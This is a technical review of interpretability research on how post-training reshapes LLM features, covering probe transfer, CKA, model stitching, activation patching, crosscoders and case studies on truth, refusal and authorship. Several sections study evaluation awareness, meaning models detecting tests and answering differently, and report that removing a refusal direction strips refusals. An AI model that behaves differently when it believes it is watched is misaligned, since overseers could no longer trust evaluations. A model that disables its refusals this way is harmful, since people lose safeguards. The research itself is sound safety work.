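A probe trained on the base model sometimes works better on the instruction-tuned model than a probe trained on that model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained truth probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. On Spanish–English translations, a probe from the Llama-3.1-8B base model was 98.9% accurate in the instruction-tuned model, compared with 95.2% for the instruction-tuned model's own probe. Neither probe was trained on the test topic, so this need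 not mean that the base model has the better truth feature. It does show that the accuracy of a probe refit on the instruction-tuned model is not an upper limit on the accuracy a linear probe can reach there.

### Rebuilding a probe from shared examples

A rotation defeats a frozen probe because the probe consists of fixed coordinates. Leask and Al Moubayed, in *Probing by Analogy*, instead write the probe's direction as a weighted sum of activations:

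w ≈ c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₖxₖ

where xᵢ is the model's activation for example i and cᵢ its weight. As few as ten activations were enough to keep the probe's performance. To move such a probe, the experimenter runs the same examples through the other model and adds up the new activations with the old weights.

In the rotated model above, suppose two sentences unrelated to testing have the base activations (3, 1) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0), which is the base probe's direction. The rotation moves the sentences to (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), so their difference becomes (0, 2). This is the direction of the tuned model's own probe, so the rebuilt probe separates the four prompts perfectly.

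If post-training turns every activation x into Ax + b, the weighted sum w becomes Aw + b(c₁ + … + cₖ). If the weights add up to zero, as in the example, the offset term drops out and the new direction is Aw. Leask and Al Moubayed describe their probes as invariant to all affine transformations, meaning any linear map plus an offset. But the plain score w·x used here preserves the ranking of prompts only under rotations, reflections, offsets and uniform scaling. If post-training stretches some directions more than others, Aw still corresponds to the old direction, but its dot product with the new activations can rank the prompts differently, so the scoring has to correct for the stretch.

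With this method, simple transformations partly explained, in some cases, why base probes do poorly on fine-tuned models. How much a successful rebuild proves depends on the shared examples. If they are evaluator and user prompts, rebuilding the probe is close to training a new one on a few labelled prompts. For a difference-of-means probe written as a sum over its whole training set, rebuilding is the same as retraining. Success could then come from a feature that post-training created. If the shared examples are unrelated to what the probe detects, success is better evidence that the tuned model has kept the base model's feature and its relation to the model's other representations.

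### The cosine between two directions

Experimenters often skip the transfer test and instead compute the cosine between the two probes' directions. Heidari and colleagues did this for four stages of Olmo 3. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the later stages' directions in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The later stages' directions had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other.

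A cosine of 0.72 is an angle of 44 degrees, but it is hard to interpret because the same 16 prompt pairs produced all the directions. Any quirk of those prompts affects every checkpoint alike, so two similar checkpoints could have a cosine near 1 even if the direction consisted mostly of quirks. Using different pairs for each model would remove this shared error but add independent noise, which lowers the cosine, so the split-half check within one model is needed here too.

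The other problem is that the cosine treats all coordinates alike. Suppose the activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.32, but the second coordinate varies so little that the two probes give almost the same scores.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, weight the comparison by how much the activations vary:

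MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Here u and v are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores, because uᵀΣv is the covariance of those scores. In the example, the correlation is above 0.999.

They compared probes for different datasets within the same model, across 24 datasets and three models. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in how well a probe transferred. The ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%. If the classes are equally common, the scores follow bell curves, and the test dataset's own probe separates the classes very well, then

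MCS ≈ d′ / √(4 + d′²)

where d′ belongs to the moved probe. An AUROC of 0.6, for example, corresponds to an MCS of about 0.18.

For base and tuned models, the equivalent is to run the frozen and refit probes on the tuned model's activations and correlate their scores. This correlation predicted transfer less closely for difference-of-means probes, where it explained 79% of the variation. In simulations, the relationship also depended on the dataset when even the best probe separated the classes poorly, so the correlation is less reliable for faint features. Computing it also requires labelled data from the tuned model, which the experimenter could use to measure transfer directly.

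### Overall similarity

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of activations without any labels. The experimenter runs the same n texts through both models, subtracts the average activation in each, and stacks the results into matrices X and Y with one row per text. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if the texts have the same arrangement in both models, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. In the rotation example it is therefore 1, although the moved probe fails.

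When the activations have more dimensions than there are texts, CKA is biased upward. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few hundred random points are all about equally far apart, so any two random sets look alike. For independent random noise with d dimensions in both models, CKA is roughly d/(d + n):

| Number of texts, with 4,096 dimensions | 238 | 4,096 | 40,960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between two sets of pure noise | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

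Laubrock computed CKA on 238 texts with about 4,000 dimensions. In the three models with published stages, the values at the text tokens were between 0.97 and 0.999. Laubrock calls this weak evidence that the representations are identical and puts more weight on the contrast with the answer position, where the median CKA was between 0.65 and 0.85 with the same number of texts. Real activations vary mostly along relatively few directions, so the bias in CKA should be smaller for them than for noise. An experimenter can estimate this bias by shuffling the order of the texts in one model and computing CKA again.

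Even an unbiased CKA provides little information about any single feature. If activations vary equally along 51 independent directions and post-training completely erases one, which could be the direction that represents being tested, CKA falls only to √(50/51), or about 0.99.

### Stitching and patching

Probes and similarity measures compare activations. To find which parts of the two networks make their answers differ, an experimenter can combine the networks and test the hybrid. The tuned model has the same architecture as the base model and starts from its weights, so one model can often continue the computation from the other's activations.

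Model stitching builds a hybrid from the embeddings and first ℓ layers of one checkpoint and the remaining layers of the other, passing the residual stream between them unchanged. Repeating this for many values of ℓ, with each checkpoint in turn supplying the lower layers, shows how many of a model's lower layers a hybrid needs to answer like that model. Laubrock first checked that the hybrids still predicted ordinary text well, and that those joined at the very bottom or top behaved like the model that supplied most of their layers.

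A hybrid can also score outside the range of its two parents. On one task, the base version of the model Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. A hybrid with only its first layer from the SFT version reached 0.73. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids were reliably outside their parents' range on this task. None of 14 hybrids were reliably outside it on a control task that both versions performed about equally well, but the models were much further from chance there, so small disturbances had less effect. Stitching shows that certain layers are enough to carry a difference into the other network, but not that those layers compute the difference in the original.

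Activation patching is more selective, because it exchanges activations at chosen tokens:

1. Run the donor checkpoint on the prompt and save its residual stream after layer k.
2. Run the recipient checkpoint on the same prompt up to layer k.
3. At the chosen positions, for example the words "AI evaluator", replace the recipient's activations with the donor's.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and measure the answer.

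The share of the difference that the exchange transfers is

(d′ patched − d′ recipient) / (d′ donor − d′ recipient)

For example, if the recipient scores 0.4, the donor −0.1 and the patched model 0.15 (all invented values), patching closes 50% of the gap between recipient and donor. Swapping the residual stream at every position is the same as stitching the two models together at layer k.

Words may matter a great deal even when patching them at one layer gives a share of zero. If the experimenter replaces the words "AI evaluator" at layer 16, the lower layers have already passed information from the recipient's own version of those words to the tokens after them. Laubrock therefore repeated the exchange at 12 different layers.

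Du and colleagues saved one model's activations for a true statement and inserted them into the other model's run on a matched false one. If this patch moves the second model's verdict toward "true", that model can use the first model's representation. Patching from the base model to the tuned model nearly always had this effect, but patching in the other direction often didn't. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and adds new ones, much like the added coordinate in the earlier example.

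Both methods require the base model to answer the question, but a probe does not. Laubrock generally left out conditions in which a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two answer words.

### Crosscoders

All of these methods except CKA start from a feature or a question that the experimenter has chosen. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, search for differences without one. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. From both models' activations for a text x, it computes a strength fⱼ(x) for each dictionary entry j, and most strengths are zero. It then reconstructs each model's activation separately:

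base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(base) + constant
chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(chat) + constant

Each entry has one strength, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model. If the base model's direction, dⱼ(base), has length zero, the entry contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Researchers assumed that such "chat-only" entries represented concepts that post-training had introduced.

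Minder and colleagues found that many of these absences came from the training penalty. To keep the dictionary sparse, the original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of

Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

to the reconstruction error. This can go wrong in two ways.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty erases a weak feature. As an invented example, suppose a concept's direction has a true length of 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model, and the penalty is twice the length of each learned direction. For a true length a, training minimizes (a − r)² + 2r, where r is the learned length. The minimum is at r = a − 1, or at zero if a is below 1. The chat direction therefore shrinks from 3 to 2 and the base direction from 1 to 0. The entry now looks chat-only, and the base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

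In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept shared by the two models with a separate entry for each. One shared entry with strength f adds f · (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖) to the training penalty. A base-only and a chat-only entry with the same strength add f · ‖d(base)‖ + f · ‖d(chat)‖, which is the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of a chat-only and a base-only entry whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

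To detect both errors, they ask how well a supposedly chat-only entry explains the base model after all. They find the multiple β of the entry's chat contribution that best fits the base activations:

β(base) = the β that minimizes Σₓ ‖β · fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(chat) − h_base(x)‖²

where h_base(x) is the base model's activation. They then divide β(base) by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that it is equally present in both. Fitting β to the reconstruction error instead of the activations reveals shrinkage, and fitting it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

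Minder and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only entries, but most of them were not specific to the chat model. They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of texts and does not penalize length. Without that penalty, training does not push a weak base direction to zero. BatchTopK also favors shared entries, because a shared entry takes up one of the limited places and two separate entries take up two. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries passed the check.

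The genuine entries also affected the output more. Minder and colleagues ranked the BatchTopK crosscoder's entries by how much longer the chat direction was than the base direction. They then added the chat contributions of selected entries to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's upper layers. For the first few words of a response, adding the top half of the ranking closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. The same ranking did not identify the important entries in the L1 crosscoder.

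A base direction of length zero is therefore a kind of null result, and the L1 penalty can produce one even when the base model has the feature. The reconstruction errors of both the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders still contained much of the difference between the models, so a faint feature might never get an entry. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that post-training created from an old one that now responds to different texts. Galichin and colleagues favour the second explanation, because dictionaries trained only on base models reconstruct chat models' activations fairly well. In addition, 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only entries respond mainly to template tokens, so some apparent differences in concepts may concern the format of a conversation.

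### The statistics of a difference

Both models read the same texts, so the analysis should pair their scores, for example with a paired bootstrap. The experimenter draws a random sample of source texts with replacement, computes both models' scores on that sample, and subtracts one from the other. Repeating this a thousand times or more gives a confidence interval for the difference. All versions of a text stay together during sampling, as in cross-validation.

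Testing both models on the same texts gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores, because a sample that happens to contain easy texts raises both. Suppose that each model's d′ has a standard error of 0.15 and that the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. The difference has a standard error of √(2 × 0.15² × (1 − 0.8)), or about 0.09. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.21, which would make a real difference of 0.3 seem compatible with chance.

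This interval only estimates how the result would vary with other texts, not with other models or with a different random seed for the same post-training. For a general claim about post-training, the unit of analysis has to be the model family. The SFT, DPO and final versions of one model are not three independent confirmations, because each starts from the one before it.

Laubrock compared the answers of base models with those of their final versions, using six model families and three collections of texts, for a total of 18 comparisons. Laubrock averaged the three comparisons within each family and ran a t-test on the six averages. The mean change in d′ was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11 (p = 0.012). A multilevel model of all 18 comparisons, which allowed for variation between families, collections and individual comparisons, gave almost the same estimate (−0.33).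 Its p-value was 0.003, but Laubrock considers that test probably too liberal because its 17 degrees of freedom are based on the number of comparisons rather than the number of families.

With so few families, it is hard to show that an effect is absent. For the short chat messages alone, the mean change was −0.19, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.16. This interval is compatible with no change, but also with a larger drop than the average over all three collections.

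## Which features base models already have and what post-training changes

How much post-training changes a feature's direction depends on the feature. The direction for truth hardly changes, the direction for refusing a request changes a lot, and the change in the direction for being tested is somewhere in between. Such results have two main interpretations. On the amplification reading, pretraining has already produced the feature, and post-training strengthens it or increases its effect on the output. On the new-feature reading, post-training builds a feature that the base model lacked, though possibly from parts it already had.

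The two readings predict different changes in a probe's direction. If post-training only amplifies a base direction v, the new direction is c·v with c above 1, and the cosine between old and new stays at 1. If post-training also mixes in another base feature u, perpendicular to v and equally long, the new direction is v + k·u and the cosine falls to

1 / √(1 + k²)

which is 0.71 when k = 1. Because noise also lowers the cosine, a value below 1 does not by itself rule out amplification.

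### Being tested

Heidari and colleagues fitted a direction to their 16 prompt pairs at four stages of the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Olmo 3 (base, SFT, DPO and Think, the final reasoning model). They used each direction to rank MASK prompts against WildChat messages. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 at every stage, including the base model. It rose clearly after SFT and changed little in later stages.

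The cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 between the base direction and the later ones correspond to k = 0.96 in the smaller model and k = 0.67 in the larger one. At face value, SFT added a component almost as large as the original in the smaller model and two thirds as large in the larger one. The later stages added almost nothing, since their directions nearly coincide. Heidari and colleagues conclude that base models already have evaluation awareness and that SFT amplifies it.

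This result does not clearly show that the feature is "already present" in the base model. MASK prompts often give the model a role and detailed instructions, such as a shop manager who must blame a closure on the safety of the area, while WildChat messages are ordinary requests. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect such differences because the 16 pairs used to train it hold style and content fixed. The pairs control for style and content during training, but not when the direction is tested on the two collections. "AI evaluator" is a more technical phrase than "real user", and text from the internet may well associate it with formal instructions. The base model's direction could then rank MASK prompts above WildChat messages even if the model had no notion of a test.

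Their control with random directions does not settle this, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. Random directions therefore average 0.5 however much the two collections differ. A more demanding control would use a direction computed from 16 pairs with an unrelated contrast, such as "You are talking to a lawyer" and "You are talking to a neighbour". If that direction also separated MASK from WildChat, the separation would not be specific to the evaluator direction.

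The choice of layer also matters. With 100 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.04, so sampling noise alone would hardly produce 0.7. But in the Olmo models the AUROC falls below 0.5 at several layers. If a direction picks up format and its sign varies from layer to layer, some layers will score below chance and others well above it, and a claim about the best layer uses only the high scores. Heidari and colleagues do plot every layer. They could have removed the bias from picking the best layer by choosing it on prompts from two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which they already used to set a threshold for accuracy, and then testing it on MASK.

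The probe reads the last token of the chat template, so some of the rise after SFT could come from the model collecting information better at that token rather than from a stronger feature.

### Remarks about tests, and steering

Heidari and colleagues also measured how often the models mention being tested. For each model, GPT-5.4 scored three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it expects a test). The table gives the share of answers that scored above 0.

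| Olmo 3 | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

In the larger model, such remarks became almost twice as common between SFT and Think, while the probe's direction stayed almost unchanged. The probe also poorly predicts which prompts will lead to a remark. Across the six models in the main study, the rank correlation between probe score and judge score was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of them it never exceeded the correlation for a random direction.

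Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, used 444 safety prompts to track these remarks through training. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. SFT raised the rate substantially, DPO lowered it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by a factor of about 1.5 on average over that stage.

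The training data explain part of this. For 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data, 21% of the SFT sample answers contain such a remark. A model can learn to make these remarks by imitation, without getting better at recognizing tests. The drop during DPO is harder to explain. The remarks appear in 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones. DPO favors the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, so it should have made the remarks more common.

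Steering experiments give mixed evidence of amplification. At each training stage, Heidari and colleagues added that stage's own direction to the model's activations, pushing toward "evaluator", and recorded the largest rise in the judge's score. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this rise grew from stage to stage. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it was largest in the base version, shrank after SFT, and partly recovered in Think. They report in their abstract that steering effects grow at every stage, but this holds only for the smaller model. The larger model's effects were all small, and even the largest was below any in the smaller model. For the larger model, though, the judge scored only interventions between layers 22 and 40.

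### Truth and refusal

Du and colleagues provide the clearest contrast between a feature that stays the same after post-training and one that changes. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it, Meta's Instruct version and Tulu 3 SFT, which other developers fine-tuned.

For truth, each prompt contained four labelled example statements before the statement to judge, so that the base model could do the task too. The truth directions from the three models had high cosine similarity. When both probes were applied to the Instruct model's activations, the base model's probe scored within four percentage points of the Instruct model's own probe on all six test topics, doing better on three and worse on three.

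The base model's truth direction can also steer the Instruct model. Du and colleagues added or subtracted a truth direction and measured how far the model's verdict moved toward the opposite one, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. Steering the Instruct model with its own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88, depending on the topic, and steering it with the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90. The Instruct model's later layers therefore respond to the base model's direction as they do to their own, which probe transfer alone would not show.

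For refusal, they took the difference of means between 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, and searched all layers and token positions for the most effective direction. The base model's direction had a very low cosine with the other two. They then removed a direction from the Instruct model's activations on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones, and counted refusals:

| Direction used in the Instruct model | Refusals of harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
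|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base direction is not inert, however. Adding it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, and it raised the base model's own refusals from 1% to 59%. (Removing it from the SFT model had no effect on harmful requests.)

The row for the SFT model shows that two separate rounds of training, neither building on the other, produced directions that are largely interchangeable for causing refusals. This would be less surprising if the base model supplied suitable parts than if each round had built its direction from nothing. Earlier work that Du and colleagues cite also found that an instruction-tuned model's refusal direction causes refusals in its base model, so some of the mechanism that turns this direction into a refusal must exist before post-training.

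The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" mostly contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones. In the Instruct model, the same two sets of requests also differ in whether the model is about to refuse. The low cosine may therefore be between a direction for harmful content and a direction for refusing. An experimenter could look for a refusal feature in the base model by comparing the harmful requests it refuses with those it answers.

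### Harmfulness from the start of pretraining

Other researchers tracked harmfulness across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished assistant. For each one, they computed the difference of means between harmless instructions and harmful prompts from seven categories, such as violence, hate speech and financial crime. They used layer 15 at every checkpoint because it gave the highest AUROC in the finished model.

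The AUROC was close to its maximum even with random weights, so the score must come from words and format. When the researchers had a language model reword the test prompts, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The expected pattern, with the untrained network near chance and the AUROC rising during pretraining, appeared only on test sets where the harmless prompts were edited versions of the harmful ones with the same structure. Paraphrasing the harmless prompts made their structure different again and brought back the high early scores.

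Harmfulness would count as "already present" before training began if the standard were a high score on held-out prompts, as it usually is. The test of the evaluator direction is harder because its training and test prompts come from different sources, but it would still be useful to repeat it on a nearly untrained network. Olmo's developers have published early checkpoints, so an experimenter could run the 16 pairs on one with nearly random weights and see whether the direction still separates MASK from WildChat.

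The harmfulness directions also changed orientation during training. They shifted most between the base model and SFT and changed little in later stages, as Heidari and colleagues found for testing. All seven categories shifted in nearly the same way, which suggests that SFT reorganizes the activation space in general. If so, we may learn little about testing in particular from the evaluator direction's cosine of 0.72. Comparing it with the cosines of unrelated features in the same two checkpoints would show how much of the change is specific to testing.

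The researchers then steered the finished model with directions from six checkpoints. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints could not control refusals reliably and tended to make the output incoherent unless the researchers scaled them. Those from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward had modest, predictable effects, and those from post-trained checkpoints greatly increased refusals even when the steering was weak. Steering in the harmless direction lowered refusals only slightly.

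These results count against pure amplification. Every direction acted on the same finished model, so greater sensitivity in its later layers would have helped the base direction as much as the directions taken later in training. The directions also had similar lengths by late pretraining. The post-trained directions probably worked better because they point somewhere else, perhaps toward refusing as well as toward harm. The Llama results support the same conclusion and are more extreme, since the base direction caused almost no refusals in the Instruct model.

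### Task preferences

Base models don't choose tasks as an assistant does, so one might not expect their activations to predict such choices. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a researcher repeatedly gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-27B two tasks and let it pick one to complete. From these choices the researcher estimated a utility μ for each of 10,000 tasks, such that

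P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

The researcher then used a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations for a prompt containing only that task. To check that the probe had not just learned which topics have high utility, such as mathematics, the researcher left each of 12 topics out of training in turn and tested the probe on it.

| Input to the probe | Correlation with utility on left-out topics |
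|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.82 |
| Base model | 0.63 |
| Small text-embedding model | 0.35 |

All three rows use the instruction-tuned model's preferences as the target. The base model's 0.63 therefore measures how well its activations predict another model's choices, and does not show that it has preferences of its own. The gap between the two models was largest for harmful requests, security and legal topics, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding. Post-training concentrates on most of these areas.

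A commenter questioned whether the comparison was fair, since the probe appeared to read a turn marker that the base model had never encountered in training. The researcher replied that only the instruction-tuned model's probe read the turn marker, while the base model's probe read the last ordinary token of the prompt. The base model was therefore not tested on an unfamiliar token, but the two probes still read different positions. The researcher planned to try averaging over the whole prompt, but conceded that even then, post-training might only have taught the model to gather information at the turn marker. In that case, the difference between 0.63 and 0.82 would be little evidence of a difference in preferences.

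Another objection was that the baseline, a text-embedding model, had only 22 million parameters. When the researcher replaced it with an embedding model of 8 billion parameters, the score came close to the base model's. The base model may therefore mostly contribute a good description of the task.

The researcher offers two explanations for the base model's score. A base model has to predict text by people with many tastes, so it may learn to represent what the current speaker values, and post-training may then apply that representation to the assistant. Alternatively, the base model may have only descriptive features that happen to correlate with the assistant's preferences, and post-training may turn them into something that drives choices. The first explanation is closer to amplifying an existing feature, and the second to building a new feature from existing ones. The larger embedding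 model's score favours the second, though that model is built on a language model and could contain the same features as the base model.

In the instruction-tuned model, system prompts that stated a love or dislike of a subject, such as cheese, shifted the model's choices and the probe's scores together, with a correlation of 0.95 on the affected tasks. A purely descriptive feature should not shift this way, because the task itself stays the same. Repeating the test on a base model, using documents about characters with different tastes, would help decide between the two explanations.

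### Input and output positions

The position a probe reads may also determine whether post-training seems to matter. Laubrock's authorship probes transferred between base and final models with little loss when they read the text itself, but less well when they read the position where the answer forms.

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, found a similar split on five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a scenario plausible. They trained one set of linear probes on activations averaged over the text to be judged, and another on activations averaged over the model's answer. Probes on the text were about equally accurate for base and instruction-tuned models in the lower layers and slightly more accurate for the tuned models in the upper layers. Their accuracy peaked at the same depth in both.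 The tuned models' activations over the answer contained much more information about the correct judgment than the base models' did. Waldis and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes how a model expresses information it already encoded.

The finding about the text is strong evidence that pretraining had already made these judgments decodable. The finding about the answer is harder to interpret, because the answer tokens include the word "yes" or "no". A probe can read that word, so its accuracy should rise whenever the model answers correctly more often, as the tuned models did. This explanation also fits the result that probes on the answer agreed with the model's actual responses most often in the early layers, where an activation still mostly reflects its own token. Probing the last position before the answer begins would give a cleaner comparison.

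### Stronger parts or new combinations

Galichin and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features activate, and they tested this by studying refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a sparse autoencoder only on the base model, giving a dictionary of 65,536 entries. They then selected the 64 entries whose strength rose most on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They approximated the chat model's refusal direction with a weighted sum of each set, and used each approximation to steer the chat model.

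| Model used to select the entries | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Only five entries appeared in both sets, so harmful requests activate mostly different entries in the two models. Most of the entries that respond to harm in the base model do not produce refusals later. This could explain why Du and colleagues found such different directions in base and tuned models, even though the tuned model may have built its direction from features the base model already had.

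It is unclear whether that material predates fine-tuning. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary has about 28 times as many directions, so sums of its entries can approximate a wide range of directions, including ones that had no meaning in the base model. The approximation's cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction also leaves about 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained. Still, removing the approximation was about as effective as removing the true direction, so the explained part seems to be what matters for refusal. Checking what ordinary text activates the 64 entries would show whether they had a stable meaning before fine-tuning.

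Post-training simply amplifies some components that the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One group of heads, in earlier layers, carries the user's stated opinion, and a later group retrieves the answer. The two models shared seven of their ten most influential opinion heads and nine of their ten most influential retrieval heads. Post-training barely changed the retrieval heads' effects, but the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

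That comparison probably exaggerates the increase, because choosing the heads with the largest effects in the tuned model favours heads whose effects were inflated there by chance. A line relating the early heads' effects in the tuned model to those in the base model has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that, in three model families, the base models already have heads that represent the task a prompt calls for. These heads are largely in the same places as in the tuned models and have comparable effects, but the tuned models have more of them for most tasks.

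Amplification therefore describes the opinion heads well, and recombination is the better account of refusal. Neither is needed to explain the results for truth, because the base model's direction works about as well as the tuned model's. The existing results for the feature that represents being tested fit both accounts, partly because Heidari and colleagues steered the model at each training stage with that stage's own direction. An experimenter could instead add the base model's direction to the SFT model's activations, as Du and colleagues did for refusal. If the base direction increased the number of remarks about tests as much as the SFT direction did, that would favour amplification. If it had almost no effect while the SFT direction worked, that would mean SFT had added something that the 16 pairs did not pick up in the base model.

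## Information that can be decoded but does not reach the answer

Counting remarks about tests measures only what a model writes. A model that never makes such a remark may have no feature for testing, or it may have the feature without commenting on its prompts. Yes-or-no answers can mislead in the same way. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written some of the messages itself, answered "human" nearly every time and labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. But its confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt.

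### Who wrote the text?

Laubrock's main experiment compares probes with the answers of six base models and their final post-trained versions. The German texts were chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, with human and AI versions of each. The score for an answer is the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human". This score can rank the texts even when a model gives them all the same answer. In 23 of 36 conditions, more than 95% of the texts got the same answer.

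| d′ for telling AI texts from human ones | Chats | News | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, no model | 1.73 | near the maximum | near the maximum |
| Probes at two thirds of the depth (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of base models (median) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Answers of final models (median) | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

On the same plain prompt, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34. For three models with published training stages, most of the drop came during SFT.

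A d′ below zero means that the human chats pushed the answer toward "AI" more than the AI chats did. A habit of answering "human" cannot explain this, because it lowers every score equally. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and low readability as signs of an AI, but the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, though this cannot be tested with the data.

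The probes show that the models' activations contain enough information to distinguish AI texts from human ones, though an experimenter who saw only the models' answers might conclude that the models can't do it. But the text itself also contains enough information, and word frequencies did at least as well as the probes. On the chats, even a probe on the average input embedding, before the network had processed anything, reached 1.48.

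In *Represented but misread*, authorship is linearly decodable, but the probe scores could come entirely from ordinary vocabulary and style that the model carries forward for other purposes. The scores do not show that anything in the activations stands for "an AI wrote this", so "represented" in the title can only mean that authorship is decodable. Laubrock accepts that the unused information was largely lexical and stylistic.

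The probes also found no single direction for authorship. Probes trained on news segments ranked the chat texts in the wrong order, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the Gemma and Qwen models. Word-frequency classifiers trained on other news articles showed the same reversal, so it comes from the texts. A model that applies one rule to every text can therefore score above chance on news and below chance on chats without misreading any internal feature for authorship.

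### Labels give the probe an advantage

A probe trains on labelled texts from the same collection it is tested on, so it learns which cues matter there, while the model has to answer without that help. Laubrock found that putting two labelled examples in the prompt hardly helped, but 16 reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. Part of the gap between probe and answer was therefore due to a lack of instruction about the task. This does not explain the whole gap, since the post-trained model still did worse than its base model after 16 examples in all five comparisons.

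To test the effect of labels directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments of who wrote a news text, with either correct or random labels.

| d′ of the answers after fine-tuning | News segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Probes at the text positions hardly changed. The model seems to have learned from the correct labels to answer using the differences between AI-written and human-written news, which mislead it on chats.

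Laubrock checked this text by text. A probe trained on news in the original base model gave each chat a score, and these scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. For models trained on random labels, the correlation was 0.04. Controlling for a word-frequency classifier trained on the same news lowered the 0.68 only to 0.63. The base model's activations seem to contain information about news authorship that this classifier did not capture, and a little training was enough to connect it to the answer. This is better evidence for a representation than the probe scores alone, but it concerns the authorship of news, not of text in general.

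### Where post-training changed the answer

When Laubrock's probes were moved between base and final models, they lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at the text positions. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network. Probes retrained at that position also did worse after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one collection, so some information had become harder to read there.

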